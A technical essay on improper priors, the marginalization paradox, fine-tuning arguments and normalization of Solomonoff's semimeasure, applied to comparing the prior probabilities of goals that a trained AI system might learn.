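The drawback is that a type of goal can have the same probability within every part of a list without having that probability in the whole list. Taraldsen and Lindqvist discuss an example by Gelfand and Sahu that is easy to adapt to goals. Suppose the possible goals are "collect exactly *k* coins" and "visit exactly *k* cells", for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with weight 1. We can pair each collecting goal with the visiting goal that has the same number. Given any pair, a collecting goal has probability 1/2. We can also split all the goals into groups of three, each containing "collect *k*",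 "visit 2*k* − 1" and "visit 2*k*". Given any of these groups, a collecting goal has probability 1/3.

A distribution is conglomerable if any claim that has the same probability given every part of a division also has that probability overall. A proper, countably additive distribution on a list always has this property, because the overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities given each part. In the finitely additive lottery, each part has probability zero, so the overall probability can't be calculated this way. A collecting goal has probability 1/2 given every part of one division and 1/3 given every part of the other, so any overall probability conflicts with at least one of them.

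Someone who chooses 1/2 can accept a pair of trades that is certain to lose money. They pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the goal is a collecting one, and then learn which group of three contains the goal. Whichever group it is, they now value the ticket at about 33 cents and will sell it for that, so they lose about 17 cents.

Taraldsen and Lindqvist avoid this by not giving collecting goals an overall probability. They accept both figures, 1/2 for someone who knows which pair the goal is in and 1/3 for someone who knows which group of three it is in. Similarly, if A-goals outnumber B-goals 3 to 1 at every level of complexity but the total weight is infinite, it does not follow that A-goals are three times as likely overall, because another way of grouping the same goals would give another ratio.

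### When evidence makes the total finite

Evidence can turn an improper prior into a proper distribution. Updating by Bayes' theorem multiplies each goal's weight by its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that were the learned goal. If the new weights have a finite total, they can be normalized into a proper distribution.

Suppose that the average likelihood of the *n*-bit goals is 2^(−*n*). Lengths 0, 1, 2 and so on then contribute 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on to the total weight, which is 2. The goal now has at most 3 bits with probability 1.875/2, or about 94%. Even lengths contribute 4/3 and odd lengths 2/3, so the odds of an even length are 2 to 1 and no longer depend on a cutoff.

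Observing behaviour may not make the total weight finite. Suppose that bit *k* of a string records whether the goal approves of history *k*, and that observers learn the first 10 bits. At every length from 10 bits up, one string in 1,024 fits the observations. Each of these lengths still contributes 1/1,024, so the total is still infinite. A million observations would make each contribution smaller, but the contributions would still be equal, so their sum would be infinite. For the total to be finite, the data must count more heavily against descriptions as their length increases.

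The same problem arises in ordinary statistics. Taraldsen and colleagues consider a random event that occurs at an unknown rate λ, with prior weight 1/λ. If a researcher watches and sees no events, the posterior weights still have an infinite total, because seeing none is almost certain when the rate is near zero. J. B. S. Haldane's related prior for success rates gives an improper posterior until the trials include at least one success and one failure. A developer who used Haldane's prior and saw an agent go to the right end in 20 tests out of 20 still couldn't calculate the probability that the agent nearly always does so.

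The same researchers treat this case differently across papers. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (Lindqvist and Taraldsen, 2017) treats the posterior as undefined. Taraldsen and colleagues keep it because it still shows that high rates have become less credible. If someone then watches for longer and sees events, updating in two steps gives the same proper posterior as using all the data at once.

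Comparing two families of goals is harder. An improper prior has no natural scale. Giving each coin-number goal a weight of 5 instead of 1 leaves the ratios among them unchanged, but it makes the coin family five times heavier relative to a family of cell-number goals, even if the evidence has made both totals finite. Proper priors avoid this problem because each must add up to one. *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* (Barnes, 2017) makes the same distinction in physics. An improper prior can be harmless for estimating a parameter within a theory, because its arbitrary scaling constant cancels, but that constant still affects the result when testing the theory as a whole.

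### The marginalization paradox

In the early 1970s, the statisticians Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek showed that calculations with improper priors can give two different answers to the same question. In an example that Lindqvist and Taraldsen work through, *X* and *Y* are the waiting times for two random events, which occur at rates θφ and φ respectively, so θ is the ratio of the rates. A statistician wants to know θ and has a proper prior π(θ), but gives every positive value of φ the same weight.

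Let *z* be the ratio *Y*/*X*. Someone who knows both *x* and *z* can calculate that the posterior for θ is proportional to

θπ(θ) / (θ + *z*)³.

This formula does not contain *x*, so it seems that someone who knew only *z* should get the same answer. But the probability density of *z* depends only on θ and equals θ/(θ + *z*)². Multiplying by the prior gives a posterior proportional to

θπ(θ) / (θ + *z*)².

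Suppose θ is either 1 or 3, with equal prior probability, and *z* = 1. The first formula gives odds of 8 to 3 in favour of θ = 1, and the second gives 4 to 3.

Dennis Lindley had based his 1965 textbook on Rényi's theory, but Taraldsen and colleagues report that he retracted the idea in 1973 because of the paradox.

Lindqvist and Taraldsen locate the error in the step that drops *x*. That step is valid for proper distributions, but for improper ones it also requires that *z* alone meet the condition for conditioning. The condition fails for *z* because any range of its values has infinite weight when summed over every φ. The posterior given only *z* therefore does not exist, even though the posterior given both *x* and *z* does.

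*The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* (2007) describes another resolution, treating an inference from an improper prior as a limit of inferences from proper ones. The contradiction cannot arise with proper priors. If φ is uniform between 0 and a maximum *M*, for example, someone who knows only *z* should use the second formula, while the first is nearly right for any fixed *x* once *M* is large enough. But raising *M* makes large values of φ more likely and waiting times shorter, so the chance that *X* is at least as long as that fixed *x* falls towards zero. The two formulas are therefore different kinds of limit.

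The same mistake is easy to make with goals. Someone might give "collecting" and "visiting" a probability of 1/2 each, then give every target number *k* a weight of 1. The 1/2 is then only the probability of a collecting goal given a particular *k*. It is not the prior probability of a collecting goal, because both kinds have infinite total weight. Lindqvist and Taraldsen explain the same point for θ.

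### Using a large cutoff as an approximation

Many textbooks avoid improper priors by restricting attention to a large set with finite weight. This works well for comparing two classes of finite weight. For example, if the set contains every string up to some maximum length, the strings of up to 3 bits outweigh the string 0 by 8 to 1 for any maximum of at least 3 bits. Harremoës notes that posteriors from larger and larger sets also converge to the posterior from the full improper prior, when that posterior exists.

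He objects to relying on this for two reasons. First, the set should be chosen before anyone sees the data, and some possible observations will always lead to very different answers under the restricted and full priors. If the limit is 99 bits and the agent then behaves in a way that only longer descriptions predict, the restricted prior gives zero weight to every description that predicts the behavior. Second, the restriction often conflicts with the reason for choosing the prior. Someone who gives every length the same weight because no length seems special has no reason to stop at 99.

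### The dispute over fine-tuning

Philosophers have had a similar debate about the constants of physics. According to the fine-tuning argument, life could exist only if certain constants lay within narrow ranges, so a universe that supports life is very unlikely to arise by chance and needs an explanation, such as a designer or many universes.

McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*, argue that the narrow ranges cited in the fine-tuning argument do not yield a probability. Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrates the objection with a constant *K* that must lie between 8.0 and 20.2. If *K* could be any positive number up to one million, a uniform distribution would give this range a probability of 0.0000122. If *K* can be any positive number, there is no uniform probability distribution.

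Taking the limit as the cutoff grows gives the range a probability of zero, but it gives the same probability to the range from 0.0000000001 to 10,000,000,000, which nobody would call finely tuned. McGrew and colleagues consider this absurd. In *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005) likewise object that every finite range would be equally improbable.

Pruss accepts the result and also defends the "coarse-tuning" argument. He imagines an explosion at a random place in an infinite universe. It is more than 10^44 times as likely to occur in the Andromeda galaxy as within a thousand miles of Earth. Neither place has a positive probability, but the comparison makes sense because, in Rényi's terms, both regions have finite volume. Pruss infers that people on Earth have nothing to fear, and uses finite additivity to justify giving every finite region probability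 zero. Rewriting the laws in terms of *C* = *e*^(−*K*) turns the infinite range of *K* into the finite range from 0 to 1 and changes which values look improbable, which is another problem that Pruss admits he cannot solve.

Barnes agrees that a uniform distribution over an infinite range is useless, but denies that physicists need one. Without a proper prior for its constants, a theory makes no testable predictions, so the objection would apply to much more than fine-tuning. Existing theories break down above the Planck scale, an extremely high energy at which gravity and quantum mechanics conflict, which limits the range of some constants. For others, physicists expect values near 1, so the prior need not be uniform. Barnes estimates that, with a uniform prior up to the Planck scale, the probability that the energy of empty space permits life is about 10^(−90).

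*Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (2021) also accepts the objection as it applies to uniform priors. Friederich's *Fine-Tuning* (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that recent defenders tend to rely instead on what a person should rationally expect. They appeal to criteria such as simplicity, which do not select any particular distribution.

Barnes's two repairs also apply to goals. A real network's limited memory would limit the list of possible goals, and a stronger penalty on long descriptions would make the total weight finite. Either repair needs to be justified by facts about training, just as Barnes relies on facts about physical theories. Without a repair, an argument that short goals are unlikely because long ones have infinite total weight is a coarse-tuning argument, since it would work equally well if "short" meant anything under a billion bits.

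### Testing a ratio

We can test a claim that A-goals are more likely than B-goals by multiplying each goal's weight by the likelihood of any evidence given that goal, then adding up the weights in each class separately, without computing the total over all goals. The table assumes that the classes do not overlap, except in the first row, and that the cutoff eventually admits every goal.

| Weights of the two classes | Example | Odds |
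|---|---|---|
| Both finite and positive | Strings of up to 3 bits against the string 0 | Defined: 8 to 1 |
| One finite, one infinite | Strings of up to 3 bits against all longer ones | Approach zero under every cutoff, however large the finite class |
| Both infinite, and the ratio settles as the cutoff rises | Even lengths against odd lengths | Depend on the cutoff: 1 to 1 by length, 2 to 1 by the running times above |
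| Both infinite, and the ratio never settles | The alternating blocks of lengths above | Undefined, even with a cutoff by length |
| Both zero | Two single tickets in de Finetti's lottery | Undefined |

If the odds depend on a cutoff, the argument also needs a reason, based on how training works, to prefer that cutoff. A known limit on running time would be such a reason, but the convenience of listing descriptions by length would not.

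## Finding the probability lost to programs that never answer

The weights of self-delimiting programs that produce goals can add up to less than one, because some programs run forever without producing anything. The loss matters to a comparison between goals only if it affects one side more than the other.

### Random bits in, one object out

Solomonoff's prior gives the probability that a universal machine prints a particular object when fair coin tosses supply its input, one bit at a time as the machine reads them. The tosses are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one, so the prior gives more probability to objects that have short programs.

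Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, consider a string of one hundred 1s. If we write down the results of coin tosses, this string has probability 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), like any other string of its length. If a 40-bit program prints it (the length is invented for illustration), the machine produces it with probability at least 2^(−40), or about 10^(−12), which is about 10^18 times higher.

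The version of the prior for finite objects, *m*, counts only programs that halt. Each of these prints exactly one object, so the sum of *m*(*x*) over all objects is Gregory Chaitin's halting probability, Ω. This sum is below one on every universal machine because some programs run forever.

In this variant of the earlier four-program machine, two programs print the same goal:

| Program | Probability | Result |
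|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Prints goal A |
| 10 | 0.25 | Prints goal B |
| 110 | 0.125 | Runs forever |
| 111 | 0.125 | Prints goal A |

Here *m*(A) is 0.625, *m*(B) is 0.25, and the remaining 0.125 is lost to programs that never answer. In 800 runs we should expect about 500 A's, 200 B's and 100 runs that never end. The odds of A over B are 2.5 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 if we count only the shortest program for each goal.

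The lost mass differs from the share of bitstrings that fail to halt. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* shows that on a universal self-delimiting machine, the probability that a random string of *N* bits is a halting program approaches zero as *N* grows. On the four-program machine, only one of the eight three-bit strings is a halting program, and no four-bit string is. The machine still halts in seven runs out of eight, because most long strings begin with a shorter program that halts.

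The size of the loss also depends on the machine, and it is a poor guide to whether a comparison between goals is reliable. For any universal machine *U*, we can build another universal machine *V* that checks whether its input starts with seven zeros and, if so, runs *U* on the rest. All other inputs have a total probability of 127/128. If *V* loops on all of them, it loses more than 99% of the probability, but every goal has exactly 1/128 of its weight on *U*, so the odds between goals are unchanged. If *V* instead prints goal A and halts on all of them, it loses less than 1%, but A now outweighs all other goals combined.

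### Growing sequences

The version for sequences, *M*, uses a monotone machine, which adds bits to its output and never erases any. *M*(*x*) is the probability that the output begins with *x*. The machine does not have to halt. As *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains, after printing *x* it may print more, halt, or run forever without printing anything else. *M*(*x*) includes all three cases, but only the first contributes to *M*(*x*0) or *M*(*x*1). The semimeasure loss at *x* is the difference:

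loss(*x*) = *M*(*x*) − *M*(*x*0) − *M*(*x*1).

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define this loss for any semimeasure and give a simple example, ν, which assigns 1 to the empty string and 2^(−*n*−1) to every string of *n* bits, for *n* of at least 1. A machine can produce ν by outputting nothing if its first coin toss is 0 and copying all later tosses to its output if the first toss is 1. Both ν(0) and ν(1) are 1/4, so the loss at the empty string is 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, which is the probability that the machine never outputs a bit. Both ν(00) and ν(01) are 1/8, so the loss at 0 is zero, as it is at every other nonempty string.

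Wyeth and Hutter also prove that any semimeasure with a value of 1 at the empty string corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure on finite and infinite strings together. Under that measure, the loss at *x* is the probability that the output ends at *x*. The losses at all finite strings and the probability of endless output therefore add to 1. In their example, the losses total 1/2 and the probability of endless output is also 1/2.

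If a machine can stop at every step, all of the probability may be lost. Suppose it has a 10% chance of stopping before each new bit and otherwise prints a random one. Its output reaches 10 bits with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, and 100 bits with probability about 0.003%. This probability approaches zero as the length grows, so the probability of endless output is zero.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that *M* also has some loss at every string. Any program whose output begins with an *n*-bit string *x* can be turned into one that prints only *x*, by putting instructions in front of it to run it until it has printed *n* bits and then stop. The extra instructions take a fixed number of bits plus *K*(*n*) bits to specify *n*, so the loss at *x* is at least *c* × 2^(−*K*(*n*)) × *M*(*x*), where *c* is a positive constant.

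This minimum loss is much milder than 10% per step, because the sum of 2^(−*K*(*n*)) over all *n* is at most one. It allows a positive probability of endless output. A theorem in *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour* (Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter, 2016) implies that this probability is strictly between zero and one on every universal monotone machine, though its value depends on the machine.

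*M*(1) already includes *M*(10) and *M*(11), so summing *M* over all finite strings counts the same programs repeatedly and gives an infinite total. The values of *M* therefore can't be used as weights on a list of finite objects. If a finite table describes each goal, the right version is *m*. *M* suits goals that assign a verdict to each history in an infinite list.

### Why nobody can remove the faulty programs first

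No algorithm can identify all the programs that never answer on a universal machine, so we can't delete them before assigning weights. Given any program *p*, we can write a goal program that runs *p*, ignores its output, and then returns the value of "reach the right end". This program returns a value only if *p* halts, so a test for whether a goal program returns a value would solve the halting problem. Wyeth and Hutter point out a similar problem for sequences: no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability measures.

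No algorithm can even list all the working programs without including faulty ones. Sterkenburg gives the standard argument for total functions, which return a value for every input. Suppose an algorithm could list every computable goal that answers yes or no for each numbered history. Then we could define a goal that reverses goal 1's answer for history 1, goal 2's answer for history 2, and so on. This new goal would be computable and total, but it would differ from every goal on the list.

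This contradiction disappears if the list also includes partial goals, which are undefined on some histories. The new goal can then be on the list, say as goal *k*. To evaluate history *k*, its program has to run itself and reverse the answer, so it runs forever and the goal is undefined on that history.

Partial programs also make it possible for a class of priors to have a universal member. A prior is universal in a class if, for every other prior in the class, it gives each object at least some fixed fraction of the weight that the other prior does. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, notes that no list of weights with a finite total is universal among all such lists. For any such list, another falls more slowly and still has a finite total. For example, weights proportional to 1/*i*^1.5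 fall more slowly than weights proportional to 1/*i*², and the ratio between them grows as the square root of *i*.

Among the weightings that total at most one and that an algorithm can approximate from below, one is universal. Levin lists these weightings as *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and defines *m* as the sum of every *r*ᵢ multiplied by 1/(2*i*²). The multipliers sum to about 0.82, so the total of *m* stays below one. The weighting *m* is universal because it gives every object at least 1/(2*i*²) of the weight that *r*ᵢ does, which for *r*₅ is 1/50.

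Such a list exists because totals below one are allowed. We can run every program as if it were approximating a set of weights from below, and ignore any increase that would push the total above one. The total then never exceeds one, though no method can guarantee that it reaches one.

A universal prior in this class always loses some probability. If its total were exactly one, an algorithm could continue until the running total passed 0.999, and its estimate of every weight would then be within 0.001 of the true value. The same method would give any other accuracy, so the prior would be computable, but it isn't. For sequences, the same reasoning applies to all strings of a given length.

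A version of Sterkenburg's argument shows that no computable prior is universal. We build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the prior gives a probability of at most 0.6. After 20 bits, the prior gives the sequence a probability of at most 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. Another computable prior gives the same sequence probability one, and the ratio between the two probabilities keeps growing as the sequence gets longer. However, Sterkenburg (2017) notes in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* that a universal prior can match a fair coin on all strings up to any chosen length, so the loss of probability can be postponed to longer strings.

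We can avoid partial programs if we do not need to approximate the prior. There are only countably many computable probability measures, so we can give them positive weights that add up to one and average them to get a proper measure. In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg suggests that this is the more natural definition if we give up on computability. But no algorithm can approximate this average from below, because the average would then be computable, which it is not. The lost mass therefore comes from wanting a universal prior that an algorithm can approach, not from favouring simple goals as such.

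### Goals with values for only some histories

Several researchers have applied these ideas to goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) suggests Solomonoff's prior over reward functions as one way to judge whether a system is better described as an agent with a goal or as a device that reacts to its inputs. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) suggests the same prior for inferring a physical object's utility function from its behavior. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a measure by Vanessa Kosoy that uses the number of bits needed to specify a utility function.

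Orseau and colleagues define a reward function as one that assigns a number to every history of actions and observations, and Oesterheld defines a utility function as one that assigns a number to every complete history of the world. A randomly chosen program may return a number for some histories and run forever on others. The phrase "all programs that compute a goal" is therefore ambiguous until someone decides how to treat such programs. The consequences below are inferred from these definitions and do not come from either paper.

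Suppose that goal A on the four-program machine is "touch the coin" and goal B is "reach the right end". The programs now evaluate histories instead of printing tables:

- Program 0 searches the cells for the coin, over and over until it finds it, and then checks whether the agent touched it.
- Program 111 searches the five cells once, and returns 0 if there is no coin.
- Program 10 checks whether the agent finished at the right end.
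- Program 110 runs forever on every history.

If every history contains a coin, A has weight 0.625 and B has 0.25, as before. If some histories have no coin, program 0 never returns a value for them. A rule that counts only total programs then excludes program 0, which reduces A's weight to 0.125 and leaves B's at 0.25. This changes the odds from 5:2 in favor of the coin to 2:1 in favor of the right end.

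The same thing could happen on a realistic machine. A program that searches for something usually needs extra instructions to stop when the thing isn't there, so the total version of a search goal tends to be longer than the partial one. In this example, it is two bits longer. "Reach the right end" requires no search, so it doesn't need those instructions. The rule can therefore penalize a goal because its simplest program fails in situations that never arose in training.

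Other rules give different results:

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Remaining weight | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only programs that return a value for every history | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 to 2 |
| Count programs that return a value for every history with a coin | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 5 to 2 |
| Treat missing values as 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 5 to 2 |

Under the last rule, program 110 represents a goal that gives 0 to every history, so the remaining 0.125 is the probability of indifference. Oesterheld similarly uses constant utility functions for objects that have no preferences. But no algorithm can apply this rule to every program, because that would require detecting when a value will never arrive. An algorithm could instead use 0 for any value that hasn't arrived after a million steps, but this would change the goals that slow programs represent.

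The second rule requires someone to specify which histories matter. If there are finitely many, an algorithm can eventually confirm that a program qualifies by running it until it has returned a value for each one. Running the program can't confirm this in any finite time if there are infinitely many.

*M* has a built-in rule for partial goals, because a program that gets stuck on one history never reaches the next. This makes the weights depend on the order of the histories. In three example histories, the agent goes to the right end. The coin is in cell 5 in the first, in cell 1 in the second, and absent from the third. "Touch the coin" gives them the values 1, 0 and 0, while "reach the right end" gives 1, 1 and 1. Program 0 prints 10 and then gets stuck, so *M*(10) is 0.625 and *M*(11) is 0.25. After two histories, the odds are 5 to 2 for the coin.

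If the history without a coin comes first, program 0 gets stuck immediately and prints nothing, which raises the loss at the empty string from 0.125 to 0.625. Program 111 prints 010 and program 10 prints 111, so the odds are 2 to 1 for the right end from the first bit onwards. Reordering the histories has changed which goal is more likely, even though the programs and the histories themselves are the same. Anyone who uses *M* in an argument therefore has to justify the order of the histories as well as the choice of machine.

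Lost weight can also distort a comparison between goals and other explanations of behaviour. Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" a prior probability of one half each. Their experiment has only four goals, one for each coloured balloon in a small grid, so they can give each a weight of 1/4. Suppose instead that the goals come from programs, and that counting only total programs leaves them with a combined weight of 0.375, while the device descriptions' weights add up to one. If every goal and every device description then predicts the behaviour equally well, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.375/1.375, or about 27%, instead of 50%.

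## Restoring the total to one and what that does to the odds

In the comparison between agents and devices, the goals had a combined weight of 0.375. Dividing each goal's weight by 0.375 makes the weights add to one and raises the probability that the system is an agent from 27% back to 50%. This keeps the odds between any two goals the same, while other ways of restoring the total change those odds and can even reverse them.

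### Dividing by the total

For a list of finite objects, such as goals printed as tables, the formula is

P(*x*) = *m*(*x*) / (the sum of *m*(*y*) over all objects *y*).

On the four-program machine, goal A has weight 0.625, goal B has 0.25, and a program that never halts has the other 0.125. Dividing by 0.875 gives A a probability of 0.714 and B 0.286, so the odds are still 2.5 to 1. We would get the same figures by running the machine many times and ignoring the runs that never halt. The division affects only claims about a single probability, such as "A has a probability of more than two thirds", which is false before the division and true after it.

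Division is less straightforward for *M*, the prior for growing sequences. The empty string already has weight one, and the losses come later, at one opening after another. Suppose that

*M*(0) = 0.5, *M*(1) = 0.4, *M*(00) = 0.30, *M*(01) = 0.05, *M*(10) = 0.38 and *M*(11) = 0.02.

As before, each bit records whether a goal approves of a history, so goals in class 10 approve of the first history and reject the second. The machine loses 0.1 of the weight before printing anything and 0.15 after printing 0. It loses nothing after printing 1 and, we assume, nothing later. The four two-bit classes therefore have a combined weight of 0.75. Class 10 has a raw weight of 0.38 and class 00 has 0.30, so the odds of 10 over 00 are 1.27 to 1. Dividing by 0.75 gives probabilities of 0.507 and 0.400 and leaves the odds unchanged.

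### Solomonoff's normalization

Solomonoff corrected the prediction of each bit separately. His normalized prior gives the empty string probability one, and then applies the rule

*M*norm(*x*0) = *M*norm(*x*) × *M*(*x*0) / (*M*(*x*0) + *M*(*x*1)),

with the matching rule for *x*1. In the example, the first bit is 0 with probability 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and 1 with probability 0.444. After a 0, the next bit is 0 with probability 0.30/0.35 = 0.857, so 00 has probability 0.476. After a 1, the next bit is 0 with probability 0.38/0.40 = 0.95, so 10 has probability 0.422. Class 00 is now ahead by 1.13 to 1, although the raw weights put 10 ahead.

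In 1,000 runs of the machine, on average, 100 stop before printing anything, 150 stop after printing 0, 300 print 00, 50 print 01, 380 print 10 and 20 print 11. Division discards the 250 runs that stopped, so 300 of the remaining 750 print 00. Solomonoff's method replaces each stopped run with a random one that printed the same bits and then continued. The replacements for the 150 runs that stopped after a 0 must also start with 0, so class 10 gets none of their weight.

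In *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2005) writes the normalized weight as the raw weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the earlier bits. At each step, this factor is multiplied by the weight of the opening so far divided by the combined weight of its two continuations. For 00 it is (1/0.9) × (0.5/0.35) = 1.59, and for 10 it is (1/0.9) × (0.4/0.4) = 1.11. Openings that differ only in their last bit have the same factor, so normalization leaves the odds of 00 over 01 at 6 to 1. For the same reason, Hutter notes, normalization never changes which prediction of the next bit has the lowest expected loss.

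Normalization can change the odds between two sequences by a very large factor. If a machine has a 10% chance of stopping at each step along one sequence and no chance of stopping along the other, the factor is about 8 after 20 steps and about 38,000 after 100.

### Dropping programs that stop

The measure mixture removes every program that stops. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define it as

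*M̄*(*x*) = the limit, as *n* grows, of the combined weight *M*(*xy*) of all continuations *y* of *n* bits.

A program that stops after printing *k* bits contributes nothing to the weight of longer strings, so it drops out of the limit. The remaining weights satisfy the addition rule for probabilities, but their total is less than one. Dividing every weight by that total, *M̄*(empty string), brings the total to one.

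In the example, *M̄*(0) is 0.35, *M̄*(1) is 0.40 and the total is 0.75. The two-bit classes get the same probabilities as under division, but the one-bit classes switch order. The odds of 0 against 1 are 5:4 under the raw weights and 7:8 under the measure mixture.

| | 0 | 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.380 | 0.020 |
| Measure mixture, normalized | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.067 | 0.507 | 0.027 |
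| Solomonoff's normalization | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.476 | 0.079 | 0.422 | 0.022 |

No probability measure can keep all the raw odds in this example. If it keeps the odds among the two-bit classes, summing their probabilities puts the odds of 0 against 1 at 0.35 to 0.40, instead of the raw 0.5 to 0.4. Campbell (2013), in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, reports Robert Solovay's more general objection that every normalization has some sequence whose relative probabilities it changes without limit.

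Under the measure mixture, comparisons between two-bit classes also depend on the weight lost at later bits. If programs with a combined weight of 0.10 printed 10 and then stopped before a third bit, class 10 would keep only 0.28, less than class 00. Solomonoff's probabilities for two-bit classes would not change, because they depend only on the weights of strings up to two bits long.

### What the choice does to two goals

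The three coin histories from the previous section show how much this can matter. Two programs represent "touch the coin". Program 0 (weight 0.5) prints 10 and then gets stuck because the third history has no coin. Program 111 (weight 0.125) prints 100. The right-end program (weight 0.25) prints 111.

Dropping the programs that stop leaves the coin with a weight of 0.125 and the right end with 0.25, so the right end is favored 2 to 1. Solomonoff's normalization instead gives program 0's weight to program 111, the only program that matches its output so far and keeps printing. The coin is then favored 5 to 2.

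That transfer seems reasonable here because both programs are versions of the same goal. But the method uses only the printed bits, so if the only other program that printed 10 had been "approve of the first history and nothing else", that goal would have received the weight instead. The result also depends on the order of the histories, as the raw odds do. With the coinless history first, Solomonoff's normalization favours the right end by 2 to 1. Dropping programs that stop gives 2 to 1 in either order, because whether a program has a value for all three histories doesn't depend on their order.

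### When the weights add up to too much

Solomonoff's formula also works on weights that are not a semimeasure. Suppose we give each opening the weight of its shortest program instead of the total weight of all its programs. In the coin example, the opening 1 then has weight 0.5, but so does 10, because program 0 prints both. The opening 11 has weight 0.25, so the two continuations of 1 have a total weight of 0.75, which is more than the weight of 1 itself. Hutter proves that with this weighting the excess occurs at almost every step of any computable sequence.

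Normalization brings the total back to one, but the odds can still be poor. Hutter constructs a universal machine on which one program of *s* bits prints zeros forever, and nearly every other program of *s* bits prints some number of zeros and then a 1, with a different number for each program. After a few zeros, the shortest program that prints another zero and the shortest program that prints a 1 both have *s* bits, so the normalized odds are even. If *s* is 10, about 1,000 of these programs print another zero and one prints a 1, so adding up all the programs gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of another zero. The even odds last for 2^*s* − 2 steps, which is more than 18 quintillion when *s* is 64.

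### Leaving the lost mass unassigned

We can also leave the lost mass unassigned and report a range of odds. On the four-program machine, if all 0.125 of it belonged to B, the odds of A over B would be 0.625 to 0.375, or 1.67 to 1. If it all belonged to A, they would be 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1, so A is more probable than B however the lost mass is divided between them.

In general, the odds lie between *w*(A)/(*w*(B) + *L*) and (*w*(A) + *L*)/*w*(B), where *L* is the lost mass. A is certain to stay ahead if its lead, *w*(A) − *w*(B), is greater than *L*. On this machine the lead is 0.375, three times *L*.

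A smaller lead can be enough if some of the lost mass could not belong to B. In the two-bit example, the 0.15 lost after a 0 could belong to 00 but not to 10, while the 0.1 lost at the start could belong to either. Class 10 leads by 0.08, but up to 0.25 of the lost mass could belong to 00, so the order could reverse. The odds range from 1.6 to 1 in favor of class 10 to 1.45 to 1 in favor of class 00.

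Unlike division, this method is sensitive to harmless changes in the machine. In the earlier example, where each of the four programs must start with seven extra zeros and all other inputs loop, the raw odds are still 2.5 to 1, but the range runs from 511 to 1 in favor of A to 204 to 1 in favor of B. A wide range may therefore reflect a wasteful programming language instead of real uncertainty about goals.

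### Lost mass as termination

The appropriate method depends on what the lost mass represents. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) treat it as a real chance that the sequence ends. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior over environments. If the environment sends no further observation, the agent can take no further action, which they call the agent's death.

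"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that the agent's choices would be the same if the lost mass were the probability of entering a permanent state with zero reward. Adding this state brings the total to one without rescaling the other probabilities. On the four-program machine, A would have probability 0.625, B 0.25 and "no goal" 0.125.

Because death has an implicit reward of zero, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are positive and seeks death if they are all negative. Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged in this setting, but with this implicit zero it can reverse them.

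Martin and colleagues also find that an agent cannot learn about this risk by surviving it. If an agent gives even odds to two environments that are identical except that one has a 10% chance of ending at each step, then after surviving 20 steps it favours the safe one by about 8 to 1. This happens whichever environment it is in, because only death could count as evidence for the risky one. The exception is when the risk comes from an action the agent never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, because the agent then has no evidence either way.

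If we apply this reading to goals, the lost mass is the probability that training produces a system with no goal. Someone who knows that the system has a goal can condition on that fact by dividing by the total. For sequences, conditioning on endless output gives the normalized measure mixture, not Solomonoff's version. But the probability of "no goal" would depend on the programming language, as the example with seven zeros shows. People who study trained systems would also have the agent's problem, because they never examine runs that produced nothing to study.

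### Lost mass as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the lost mass matches an agent's chance of dying. They suggest that a program that stops has only failed to make further predictions. The informal essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* argues against interpreting the lost mass as a chance of death. Sequences tend to end after openings with short descriptions, and many of these openings have nothing to do with an agent's destruction. An agent like AIXI could also expect its own destruction while still expecting observations to continue.

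On the ignorance reading, a semimeasure stands for a set of probability distributions, which philosophers call a credal set. Wyeth and Hutter use the core, the set of all distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. On the four-program machine, the core contains every distribution that gives A between 0.625 and 0.75 and B the rest, so the odds of A to B range from 1.67 to 3.

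In the two-bit example, Solomonoff's distribution belongs to the core because it only adds to the raw weight of each opening. The normalized measure mixture is outside the core because it gives class 0 a probability of 0.467, below its raw weight of 0.5. The mixture is therefore recommended under the termination reading but excluded under the ignorance reading. The two distributions also rank 00 and 10 in opposite orders of probability.

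A set of distributions gives a range of expected values instead of one. The Choquet integral selects the lowest value in the core. For values that are never negative, we can calculate it by adding up, over every level *b*, the weight guaranteed to outcomes worth at least *b*:

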